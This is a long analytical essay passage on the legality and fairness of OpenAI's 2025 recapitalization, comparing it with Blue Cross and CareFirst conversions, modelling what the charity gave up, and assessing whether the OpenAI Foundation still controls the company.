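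Federal tax law also requires donated assets to stay in the charitable sector, and a company that takes them over must generally pay their fair market value, as Fortune (2024) explained. A charity may merge or shrink but can never become anything other than a charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). It can only sell its assets, at a price set by arm's-length bargaining, in which each side seeks the best deal for itself. When the same people represent both seller and buyer, they must neutralise the conflict of interest.

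Together these rules give five questions to ask about any transfer:

1. **Assets:** What did the charity hold beforehand, including intellectual property, claims on profits and rights of control?
2. **Fair value:** Was what it received worth at least as much as what it gave up?
3. **Purpose:** Will the charity use what it received for its original purpose, and can it still pursue that purpose effectively?
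4. **Insiders:** Did directors, officers and employees get no more than reasonable pay for their work?
5. **Process:** Did directors without a stake on the other side make an informed decision and consider the alternatives?

A charity can still own a business. OpenAI's lawyers cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and has had commercial partnerships with Google and Yahoo. The company's staff and partners can make money without breaking the rules because the charity still directs the work towards its purpose. Mozilla is an easy case, though, since no outside shareholders compete with the foundation for the profits. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries might put their own interests above the charity's purpose, and they want some government authority to watch for this.

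A transfer becomes a diversion when the charity loses value or the value is used for something other than the charity's purpose. Suppose a cancer charity owns a laboratory worth $10 million. If it moves the laboratory into a company and gets shares worth $10 million, it has only changed the form of its wealth. If it gets shares worth $6 million, it has given $4 million to the other owners. If it gets the full $10 million but spends it on an opera house, it has still diverted the money from its purpose.

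Fair value is usually less clear than in this example. In 1999 the insurer Anthem offered $160 million for Colorado's Blue Cross plan if the plan stopped considering other bids. The plan refused and sold to Anthem for $155 million. Consumer groups argued that the plan was worth the higher amount, but they lost on appeal, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). A seller can evidently meet the legal standard without getting the highest amount offered.

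### Who can enforce the rules

The attorneys general are the main enforcers, a role the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) reaffirmed in a dispute over when a foundation's sole director had taken office. The legal scholar Brody stresses that, despite this supervision, a charity's assets do not belong to the government, and that its founders and board choose whom it serves. An attorney general can insist that OpenAI's charity pursue its mission but cannot use its shares to fund public projects such as roads.

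Directors can also sue, as the Kirbys did, but those with the right to sue over a transaction are often the people who approved it. Former directors may no longer be able to sue. According to *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), in March 2025 the judge in Musk's case dismissed a claim that OpenAI's directors had engaged in self-dealing, because neither Musk nor Zilis, both former directors, was still involved in OpenAI.

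Donors normally have no say in how a charity uses their gift, unless the gift created a charitable trust, meaning that the donor attached binding terms to it. Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails, and the judge called his chances on this point "a toss-up". In April 2025, the California attorney general's office also refused his request to sue in the attorney general's name.

The law protects the public much less when the business is a public benefit corporation. Only shareholders above the Delaware Code's ownership threshold can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Unless its own rules require more, the corporation has to report on its public benefit only every two years and need not publish the report. According to ProMarket, a typical public benefit corporation answers only to its own board about whether it serves the public at all.

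This is why it matters so much legally that OpenAI's charity kept control. In a later letter to the attorneys general, Not for Private Gain argued that the officials' authority to protect the mission extends only to the charity's board. If the board cannot direct the company, the officials cannot use the board to direct it either. The agreement with California partly fills this gap. For example, it requires OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

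### Blue Cross of California

The precedent that OpenAI's critics cite most often is that of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer. In 1993 Blue Cross, then a non-profit, moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It sold some of WellPoint's shares to the public for about $517 million and kept roughly 80% of the company. State regulators approved the transfer without requiring Blue Cross to set anything aside for charity.

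They soon changed their minds. In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013). Blue Cross offered to give $100 million to a foundation. Gary Mendoza, the Commissioner of Corporations, refused because the offer was nowhere near the value the company had built up through its charitable status, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. He judged the offer against the value of the charity's assets, though it would have been generous only if the company had owed nothing.

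The department hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on what sort of foundations should receive the money. It then required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charitable purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Blue Cross eventually gave two new health foundations more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, 32 times its first offer. The California Endowment received $900 million at first, and the California HealthCare Foundation had about $2.1 billion, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. An executive search consortium helped choose the Endowment's board.

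The settlement gave the public the value of the charity's assets and new organisations to look after them. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits, wanted the same for OpenAI, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison because OpenAI's charity was not converting into anything and would keep control of the company. This answer is weaker than it looks, because in 1993 Blue Cross also remained a non-profit and owned most of the subsidiary that held its assets, yet the regulator still objected a year later. A better distinction is that Blue Cross later became a for-profit itself, while OpenAI's charity has stayed a charity with its original mission. Outside investors had also put far more money into OpenAI than donors had, so nobody could reasonably use this precedent to claim 80% of it for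 the charity.

The lawyers also argued that the health cases relied on special statutes. The statute they cited covers charities that operate or control a health facility, so it fits hospitals better than insurers. Elsewhere, officials and courts applied the general law of charitable trusts to insurers. In 2000, a Kansas court held that the state's Blue Cross plan had held charitable assets from the early 1940s until 1969, and the plan then paid $75 million into a new foundation.

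OpenAI evidently respected The California Endowment, which the Blue Cross settlement had produced. It appointed Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the Endowment, to the commission that advised it on philanthropy in 2025. Another former Endowment executive, Daniel Zingale, convened the group.

### CareFirst

Gray (2003) found that non-profit insurers had become for-profit companies in more than a dozen states by the end of 2003. CareFirst, Maryland's non-profit Blue Cross insurer, applied in January 2002 to do the same and sell itself to WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California. WellPoint offered $1.3 billion and a year later raised this to $1.37 billion in cash. But Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003 after hearing more than 100 hours of testimony.

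ThinkAdvisor (2003) reported that Larsen said the price was too low and that CareFirst's board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company". Blackstone (2003) had valued the insurer for the state at a preliminary $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. The first offer was below that range, and the improved offer was barely inside it.

The way CareFirst's board handled the sale was a bigger problem than the price. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), the board invited bids without a formal valuation, relied on the regulators to set the price and hardly discussed what giving up non-profit status would mean. The board's consultants and bankers had said that CareFirst needed more capital, but Blackstone concluded that the company could pay for the investments it needed. The executives had also negotiated large merger bonuses for themselves.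 CareFirst later recast these as "retention bonuses", which Larsen found unlawful too. The Maryland General Assembly recorded his finding that enriching the executives was a key motive for the conversion.

CareFirst's conversion therefore failed on its valuation, its treatment of insiders and its process, whereas more money could fix the main fault that California's regulator found with Blue Cross. Maryland's conversion statute also required CareFirst to get the commissioner's approval before converting. OpenAI only had to notify the attorneys general, who would have had to go to court to stop the change.

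In a smaller case in 1996, New Jersey's Blue Cross plan agreed to buy the company that held all the operations of Delaware's plan. The Delaware charity would have kept $103 million and become a centre publishing comparisons of health services. Delaware's insurance department put the deal on hold a month before it was due to close, because it worried about the price and what the proceeds would fund. The two plans abandoned the deal the following year. The worry about what the proceeds would fund applies equally to OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have left the charity rich but doing different work.

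### Applying the tests to OpenAI

The 2019 transfer looks lawful if OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the charity exchanged its assets for a stake in the new company at fair market value, based on an independent valuation its board had requested. The charity also kept control of the company. But the lawyers named neither the valuer nor the sum, so outsiders cannot check the most important fact, which is whether the charity received fair value.

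The rule about insiders is harder to apply. OpenAI gave its employees shares of the company's profits, and its lawyers argue that it could not have recruited good researchers otherwise. That is a legitimate reason, but Brockman, who sat on the charity's board until November 2023, has become worth about $30 billion, a sum no charity could defend as a salary. The defence is that his stake was worth far less when he received it, because the company was unproven, and a court would probably judge the reward by its value at that time.

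The December 2024 plan, which OpenAI abandoned, would have had the most difficulty meeting the law's requirements on charitable purpose. The letter Not for Private Gain compared it to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to do other good works. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who signed the letter, told a journalist that a charity may change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, and OpenAI's plainly was not.

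The recapitalization of October 2025 avoided that objection by keeping the charity formally in control. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she examined whether the charity was being treated fairly, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI Group must give the charity, free of charge, the research, products and staff it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides.

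Neither attorney general ruled that the exchange was lawful. Jennings issued a statement of no objection. Bonta, her Californian counterpart, agreed not to object on the basis that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. He relied on information from OpenAI, expressly reserved his rights, and made his promise conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts. The insurance cases show that such approvals are not always final. Kentucky's insurance department approved a merger in 1993 without considering the charitable assets. The state's attorney general sued in 1997, and the buyer settled for $45 million in 1999.

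OpenAI's case is probably weakest on process. Nearly all the charity's directors were also to be directors of the company, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told reporters, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." OpenAI answers that most of its directors are independent. Microsoft was a real opponent in the bargaining, because a larger stake for Microsoft left less for everyone else, including the charity. The employees' share had no such check, because the charity had to rely on the company's own leaders and its overlapping board to keep that share down.

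### Is control an asset that somebody must pay for?

Experts disagreed about what the law requires as soon as OpenAI's plans became known in 2024. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that a buyer need not pay for control separately from the charity's share of the company's value. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study charity law at UCLA, thought the charity must be compensated for everything of value it loses, including control.

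Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and the charity's claim on its profits is worth $100 billion. On Blackistone's view, shares worth $100 billion are a fair exchange. But if investors would value the company at $550 billion once the charity could no longer overrule them, Chan Loui and Horwitz would want the charity to be paid for making that $50 billion gain possible.

Michael Labriola, a lawyer who has advised on AI fundraising, expected OpenAI to become significantly more valuable to investors if the charity's control ended. The 2026 funding rounds cast some doubt on this because they left the charity in control, so the market price of control may be modest. Control could still be enormously valuable to the mission, since the charity could not use the money from selling it to buy comparable influence over another leading AI developer.

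For that reason, the signatories of the open letter argue that no price would be enough. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* takes a middle position and would let the charity give up control if it received full compensation, had an independent board and spent its money on monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI. That would keep the charity close to its original purpose, but as a monitor it could only publish its findings and would lose its power to replace the company's directors.

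Since May 2025, OpenAI has argued that the question no longer arises because the charity has kept control. For the same reason, it dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets as irrelevant to their value. Not for Private Gain answered that the charity was moving from comprehensive power over the company's management to the narrower powers of a controlling shareholder. If control is an asset, the charity should also have received something for giving up part of it. Neither Jennings's announcement nor the agreement with California states a value for the control the charity gave up.

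## Was the charity paid fairly for what it gave up?

Whether the charity was paid fairly depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI ends up as merely a very large company, the charity may well be better off with its 26% than with its old claim on profits above the ceilings. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI might make it, the charity will have given up trillions of dollars. OpenAI has not published the total of the old ceilings or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can only estimate how valuable the company would have to become for the charity to lose from the change.

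In October 2025 the charity gave up its claim to all profits above the ceilings, reportedly 2% of the profits below them, and part of its control. It received 26% of the shares and the warrant, and kept the right to appoint the board. Control is hard to price, so this section starts with the money.

### A simple model

Let V be the total OpenAI ever pays out to those with a claim on its profits. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under their ceilings. On the old terms the charity gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. On the new terms it gets 0.26V. The new terms give the charity more when 0.26V is greater than V − C, that is, when V is less than C ÷ 0.74.

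Suppose C was $500 billion. The two sets of terms are then equally good when V is about $676 billion, and the old terms are better when V is higher. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, estimated C at about $272 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. With that estimate, the terms are equally good when V is about $368 billion. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thought Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since.

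| V | Old terms, if C is $272 billion | Old terms, if C is $500 billion | New terms (26%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $404 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

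The table leaves out the 2%, the warrant and any later dilution. C matters a lot up to about $1 trillion but hardly at all at $5 trillion, where the charity does far worse on the new terms whichever estimate is right.

OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 can't be used as V in the model, because a valuation is roughly an average over everything that might happen to a company, and the value of a claim on profits above a ceiling depends on how widely the possibilities are spread. With C at $500 billion, using the valuation as V would make the charity's old claim look worthless. But suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $250 billion or $750 billion. The average is still $500 billion, but the old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $250 billion in the second, so it would be worth $125 billion. The charity's 26% stake is worth about the same, at $130 billion.

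Now suppose OpenAI had one chance in 20 of paying out $5 trillion and would otherwise pay out about $263 billion. The average payout is still $500 billion. But the old claim is now worth a twentieth of $4.5 trillion, or $225 billion, while the 26% is still worth $130 billion. The charity loses $95 billion in the exchange, even though its old claim would have paid nothing in 19 cases out of 20. So two people could agree on OpenAI's valuation and on the ceilings but disagree about whether the price was fair, because one of them thinks AGI is more likely.

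### How high were the ceilings?

The only cap firmly on record is the one for the first investors, at 100 times their money. OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now". If that was still true of the $10 billion Microsoft reportedly promised in 2023, that investment added at most $90 billion to C. Calculating C in full would also require knowing the other multiples and what employees were entitled to.

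The reported plan to raise the ceilings by 20% a year from 2025 makes a much bigger difference. Over 15 years, a ceiling would grow 15.4-fold. Levine's $272 billion would become about $4.2 trillion, and OpenAI would have to be worth about $5.7 trillion by then for the charity to do better on the old terms. If C started at $500 billion, OpenAI would have to be worth about $10.4 trillion. These figures assume that all the ceilings rose and that investors collected nothing in the meantime, since any payout would have used up part of their entitlement.

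If OpenAI did plan to let the ceilings rise, much of the charity's loss came when OpenAI agreed to that plan, and the 2025 exchange cost the charity far less than the deal's critics believe. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. OpenAI therefore has not used what might be its best argument that the price was fair, perhaps because it would then have to explain what the charity received in return for the higher ceilings.

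### The warrant

The warrant is supposed to return some of the largest possible gains to the charity. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The price has roughly doubled at the November 2026 valuation, so it now needs to rise about fivefold in the remaining 14 years, or about 12% a year.

The condition depends on the share price, not the company's value. Ten times $500 billion is $5 trillion, but OpenAI has issued more shares since October 2025, so the company would have to be worth about $6 trillion for the share price to have risen tenfold. Further share issues will raise this figure. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires. If the price rose twentyfold by 2035 but had fallen to eight times its starting level at expiry, the Foundation would apparently get no extra shares.

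OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but has not said how many there could be or how the number rises with the share price. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* (Lovely, 2025) cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. The report relied on one unnamed person involved in the talks. Its claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, because $5 trillion is at or below the point where the warrant starts to yield shares. Either the Foundation receives a large block of shares as soon as the price passes the threshold, or the starting price is lower than the one investors were paying in October 2025.

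Even if the report is right, the warrant replaces only part of what the charity gave up. At a value of $5 trillion, with C at $500 billion, the charity would get $3.2 trillion more under the old terms. Shares worth $900 billion would make up a little more than a quarter of that difference.

A reader who replied to Mowshowitz on LessWrong guessed that the board had designed the warrant as a fair substitute for the 100-fold ceiling. Microsoft's 27% was worth about ten times what it had invested, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 100 times. But only the first investors had a ceiling of 100, and most of Microsoft's money went in later. A ceiling also gave the charity all returns above it, whereas Microsoft will keep gaining above the warrant's threshold, only somewhat more slowly.

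The only published value for what is probably the warrant is the $26.8 billion in rights to shares listed in the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. If those rights are the warrant, it was worth about 5% of the company, and the charity's whole payment came to about 31%. That helps OpenAI's case a little. But whoever valued the rights then thought the chance of a more than tenfold rise was worth tens of billions of dollars. The charity's old claim would have begun to pay at a much lower company value than such a rise would require, unless the ceilings had risen a long way first.

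### Musk's bid and the experts

In February 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the charity's control, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, as Ahmad (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's $100bn Bid to Take Over OpenAI*. Eight months later the charity received shares worth a third more than the bid, so in dollars it did better by refusing. It also kept the right to appoint the board.

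Musk's bid was for a far larger fraction of the company's value than the charity got. ABC News had put OpenAI's value at $157 billion a few months before, and $97.4 billion is 62% of that. The same fraction of $500 billion would be about $310 billion. However, the $157 billion was probably out of date by February, and Musk was bidding for control as well as profits. He also had a reason to bid high even if he expected a refusal, because a high bid made it harder for OpenAI to pay the charity little. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers used the bid to argue that his interest was more competitive than charitable, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. They may be right, but his motive would not make the money worth less to the charity. The bid at least shows that someone valued the charity's position highly, though it is too closely tied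 to the lawsuit to serve as a valuation.

The official evidence that the price was fair is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's account of the structure does not name the charity board's financial advisers or give their figures. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, says both attorneys general hired their own advisers to confirm that the deal was fair. Jennings did hire Moelis. But whatever Bonta's advisers concluded, his agreement with OpenAI relies on what OpenAI told him and contains no independent finding on price.

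According to the same podcast, OpenAI had originally proposed giving the charity about 10% to 20%. At a valuation of $500 billion, the increase to 26% was worth between $30 billion and $80 billion. The increase came after months of pressure from officials and campaigners, which suggests that the first proposal was too low. The final 26% may still have been too low.

Experts testifying under oath at the trial disagreed about how the charity had been treated. Musk's expert, Schizer, thought that its own company and Microsoft had dealt with it unfairly. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, answered that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, as Local News Matters reported. That is a serious weakness in an opinion about price. It means that Schizer had not shown how unfair the price was, but not that the price was fair. Musk also asked for as much as $134 billion for the charity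 rather than himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The figure happens to be close to the value of the charity's shares, but it was a litigant's demand, and the judge dismissed his claims without awarding anything.

### The case that the charity lost hundreds of billions

Mowshowitz estimated that the charity lost more than $250 billion, and thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion, even if its new powers of control were as strong as its old ones. He was writing in October 2025, when people already expected OpenAI to list its shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion. With Levine's estimate of C, the simple model gives a loss of $250 billion when V is about $705 billion, and $500 billion when V is about $1.04 trillion. His range is therefore roughly what the model gives if the company was truly worth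 its expected listing valuation.

Mowshowitz's estimates of the loss are much harder to support at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. He first thought that this figure left out the charity's own claim, then corrected himself, since it covered everyone's. The charity received $130 billion of the total, so it lost at most $370 billion, and that much only if the claims of Microsoft, the other investors and the staff had been worth nothing. For the charity to have lost $250 billion, those claims must have been worth just $120 billion together, which seems low when Microsoft alone was entitled to about half the profits for a long time. A loss of some tens of billions, perhaps $100 billion, is easier to defend. Mowshowitz could reply that the $500 billion valuation was itself too low, because investors didn't yet know whether the exchange would go through.

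The value of control would come on top of this. According to Lovely, Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the charity to 20% to 40% of the company, or $100 billion to $200 billion at a $500 billion valuation. A buyer might pay that much for full control of a company, but the charity kept some of its control, so it was owed at most the value of the powers it gave up.

Much larger estimates depend on AGI. The economist Anton Korinek has estimated that AGI could be worth between $1,250 trillion and $71,000 trillion to the world. Lovely used Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share to value the company at $30.9 trillion. On the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the charity nearly all the rest. On the new terms, ignoring dilution and the warrant, the charity would receive about $8 trillion and Microsoft slightly more.

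Mowshowitz called this calculation "deeply silly". He still thinks that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and his argument requires only that weaker claim. OpenAI also cannot easily dismiss such futures. When it created the ceilings in 2019, Brockman wrote that success would bring "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that all but a fraction of it would go back to the world. The charity exists because of AGI, so it should not value its assets as though AGI will not happen.

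### The defence

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the old claim was worth much less than in the model, because OpenAI would have raised less money and grown less with the ceilings in place. V would then be larger without the ceilings than with them. Suppose that OpenAI would have paid out $1 trillion with the ceilings, and that C was $500 billion. The old claim would have paid $500 billion, and 26% is worth as much only if removing the ceilings nearly doubles the total payout, to $1.92 trillion. If OpenAI would have paid out only $600 billion with the ceilings, the old claim would have paid $100 billion, and the charity comes out ahead even if removing them adds nothing.

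The evidence that the ceilings held OpenAI back is mixed. OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that "many potential investors" had declined to join its recent rounds, but according to Lovely's account of the letter, they declined because of the charity's governance. That governance has largely survived, and investors have since put in more than $120 billion. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a ceiling of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. He is surely right about that ceiling, but later investors had much lower ones. Someone asked to buy into a risky company at a valuation of $500 billion has good reason to refuse if they can make at most a few times their money.

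That is a reason to offer new investors shares without a ceiling, but Mowshowitz's best point is that it is not a reason to remove the ceilings for existing investors. Microsoft had already accepted its terms and paid. He also doubts that investors would have demanded refunds, since they had bought in when the company was valued at less than $200 billion and it was now worth $500 billion. The threat to withhold new money was more credible, because SoftBank still had $22.5 billion to pay and approved the payment only around the time of the exchange.

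Lovely points out that Microsoft could also block the restructuring, so it could charge for its consent. A charity may sensibly pay a partner to remove an obstacle, but the directors needed to compare the price with that of keeping Microsoft's ceiling and finding another way to pay new investors. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

A better defence is that the charity exchanged a claim that might never have paid anything for shares that already have a price and that it could in principle sell. Taylor also stressed that the money would arrive before AGI does. The timing matters if, as OpenAI once warned its investors, nobody can know what role money will play after AGI. A charity that wants to pay for protection against AI's dangers needs the money beforehand. It could reasonably accept $130 billion in shares now instead of a claim that is worth more on average but pays mostly in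 futures where it is too late to help.

The shares are not cash, however. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the Eyes On OpenAI coalition wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. The argument about timing depends on whether the Foundation is willing to sell shares and spend the proceeds while the money can still make a difference.

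OpenAI's supporters also point out that the stake has grown to about $260 billion, at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would have made the stake worth about $30 billion more. But the company's growth is poor evidence that the charity got a fair price, because the old claim would have gained even more from it. If C is fixed at $500 billion, the old claim rises from nothing to $750 billion as V rises from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion. The charity's $260 billion looks like a good bargain only if the ceilings were really going to rise by 20% a year, or if OpenAI could not have grown so much while it kept them.

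## Does the charity still control the company?

The charity still legally controls the company. The OpenAI Foundation can replace every director of OpenAI Group, and a committee of its board can stop the company from releasing a model. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would have to overrule the company are mostly the people who run it. The charity has openly opposed the company's chief executive only once, in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman and he returned within five days.

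### The power to appoint and to veto

According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and "can replace directors at any time". But the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board "sole power and authority" only over appointing the company's directors, so someone else may also be able to remove them. That party could not choose the successor, but the threat of removal might influence a director who wanted to stay.

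OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell itself or its main assets, to issue more Class N shares or to weaken the rights attached to them. The same goes for creating other shares that vote for directors, with an exception for Class B shares that the company issues in acquisitions. (The exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no say over directors, so their holders may be the ones who can remove them. The agreement does not explain it.)

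### What OpenAI promised the two states

Bonta and Jennings obtained nearly identical lists of commitments before they decided not to object to the recapitalization. California's list, the fuller of the two, stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute.

The most important commitment requires the company's directors to decide safety and security questions on the basis of the mission alone. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month and the company's testers want another month to test it. OpenAI Group's directors may not weigh the $500 million against the risk, as an ordinary company's directors could.

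The directors may still ask whether a delay would harm the mission, for instance by letting a less careful developer get ahead. A director who believes this counterweight argument can reach the same decision as one who cares only about money, so the rule would be hard to enforce without emails or testimony showing what the directors were thinking. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

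The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and gets its authority from a September 2024 board resolution. It can order the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the resolution and the wording of the contract.

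The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the company, but he has "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings". He has no vote as an observer, but he can hear about a risky plan before the company carries it out. The company must also send him whatever it regularly sends its directors.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general "at least 21 days' prior written notice" before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or the move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. He cannot veto the plan, but three weeks is long enough to ask a court to block it. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice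 of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

OpenAI also promised to keep both headquarters in California, but only "subject to the NFP Board's ability to advance the mission" (the NFP is the non-profit). The exception is so wide that the promise would offer little protection in a serious dispute. Bonta still named it among his main gains in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The promise mainly protects jobs and tax revenue, though it also keeps OpenAI near the California attorney general, who has power over charities that do business in the state.

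Finally, the company adopts the charity's mission, which stays as written in the charity's certificate of incorporation. This is relevant to a complaint that became popular in 2026, when Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years and found that "safely" had been dropped. An earlier tax filing referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the newer wording is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the management of non-profits, told the magazine that since neither organisation's mission mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

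The missing word "safely" matters less, because a summary in a tax filing does not set a charity's legal purpose. Jennings describes that purpose as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI's Charter already stated the mission without "safely" in 2018. The 2025 terms also bind the company's directors on safety, which the word in the tax filing never did. Removing the word did not release anybody from a duty, though it may show what OpenAI now prefers to emphasise.

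### OpenAI's claim to lead the industry

Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the recapitalization "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". His claim has good support in the documents. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, and Musk runs the company that owns xAI. No charity can dismiss these companies' directors. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's directors, whereas the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's. OpenAI's directors are also bound by a safety rule that two states negotiated and can try to enforce.

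But Taylor compares OpenAI with companies that never promised to be charities. The arrangement looks worse compared with OpenAI's own past, because until 2025 the charity managed the company through the general partner and did not have to act as a shareholder. Not For Private Gain calls the surviving safeguards "notably weaker" than the originals, though still important. Taylor's claim is also about the rights the Foundation holds, and a charity can have better rights than any competitor's overseers but seldom use them.

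### The dismissal of November 2023

In 2023 the charity still had its earlier, stronger powers, and its board had six members. Four of them, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November and removed Brockman as chair of the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

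Their reasons came out later. Sutskever had sent the other three his memo accusing Altman of lying. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Part-time directors rely on the chief executive for most of what they know, so if they could not believe Altman, they could not supervise the company, whether or not any particular model was dangerous.

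Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, and within three days it offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake too. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which buyers were very unlikely to pay if the staff left.

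The directors tried two interim chief executives and talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but the talks did not lead to a merger. By 22 November Altman was back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained on the board. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found no dispute about product safety.

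The charity's power to dismiss Altman held up legally, since no court reversed the dismissal. But the directors could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI consisted largely of its researchers and computers supplied by Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved, the charity would have kept full control of the company, but little of the company would have remained. Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their own ability to leave to protect Altman from the charity.

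The directors also made mistakes that another board might avoid. They never explained themselves properly to the staff and had no successor whom the staff would accept. So the episode does not prove that the charity must lose every such fight. But to prepare for one, directors need lawyers and advisers who work for the charity, and hardly anybody worked for it.

The Foundation can now afford such people. But almost all its wealth is in OpenAI Group's shares, which gives it a new reason to avoid a conflict with the company. If dismissing the chief executive cut the company's value by a fifth, the Foundation's stake of about $260 billion would lose about $52 billion. In 2023 the charity had only a distant claim on profits and much less to lose.

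### Nine people on two boards

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Transformer described them as largely deferential to Altman. The states accepted the overlap but asked OpenAI to find, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only the charity.

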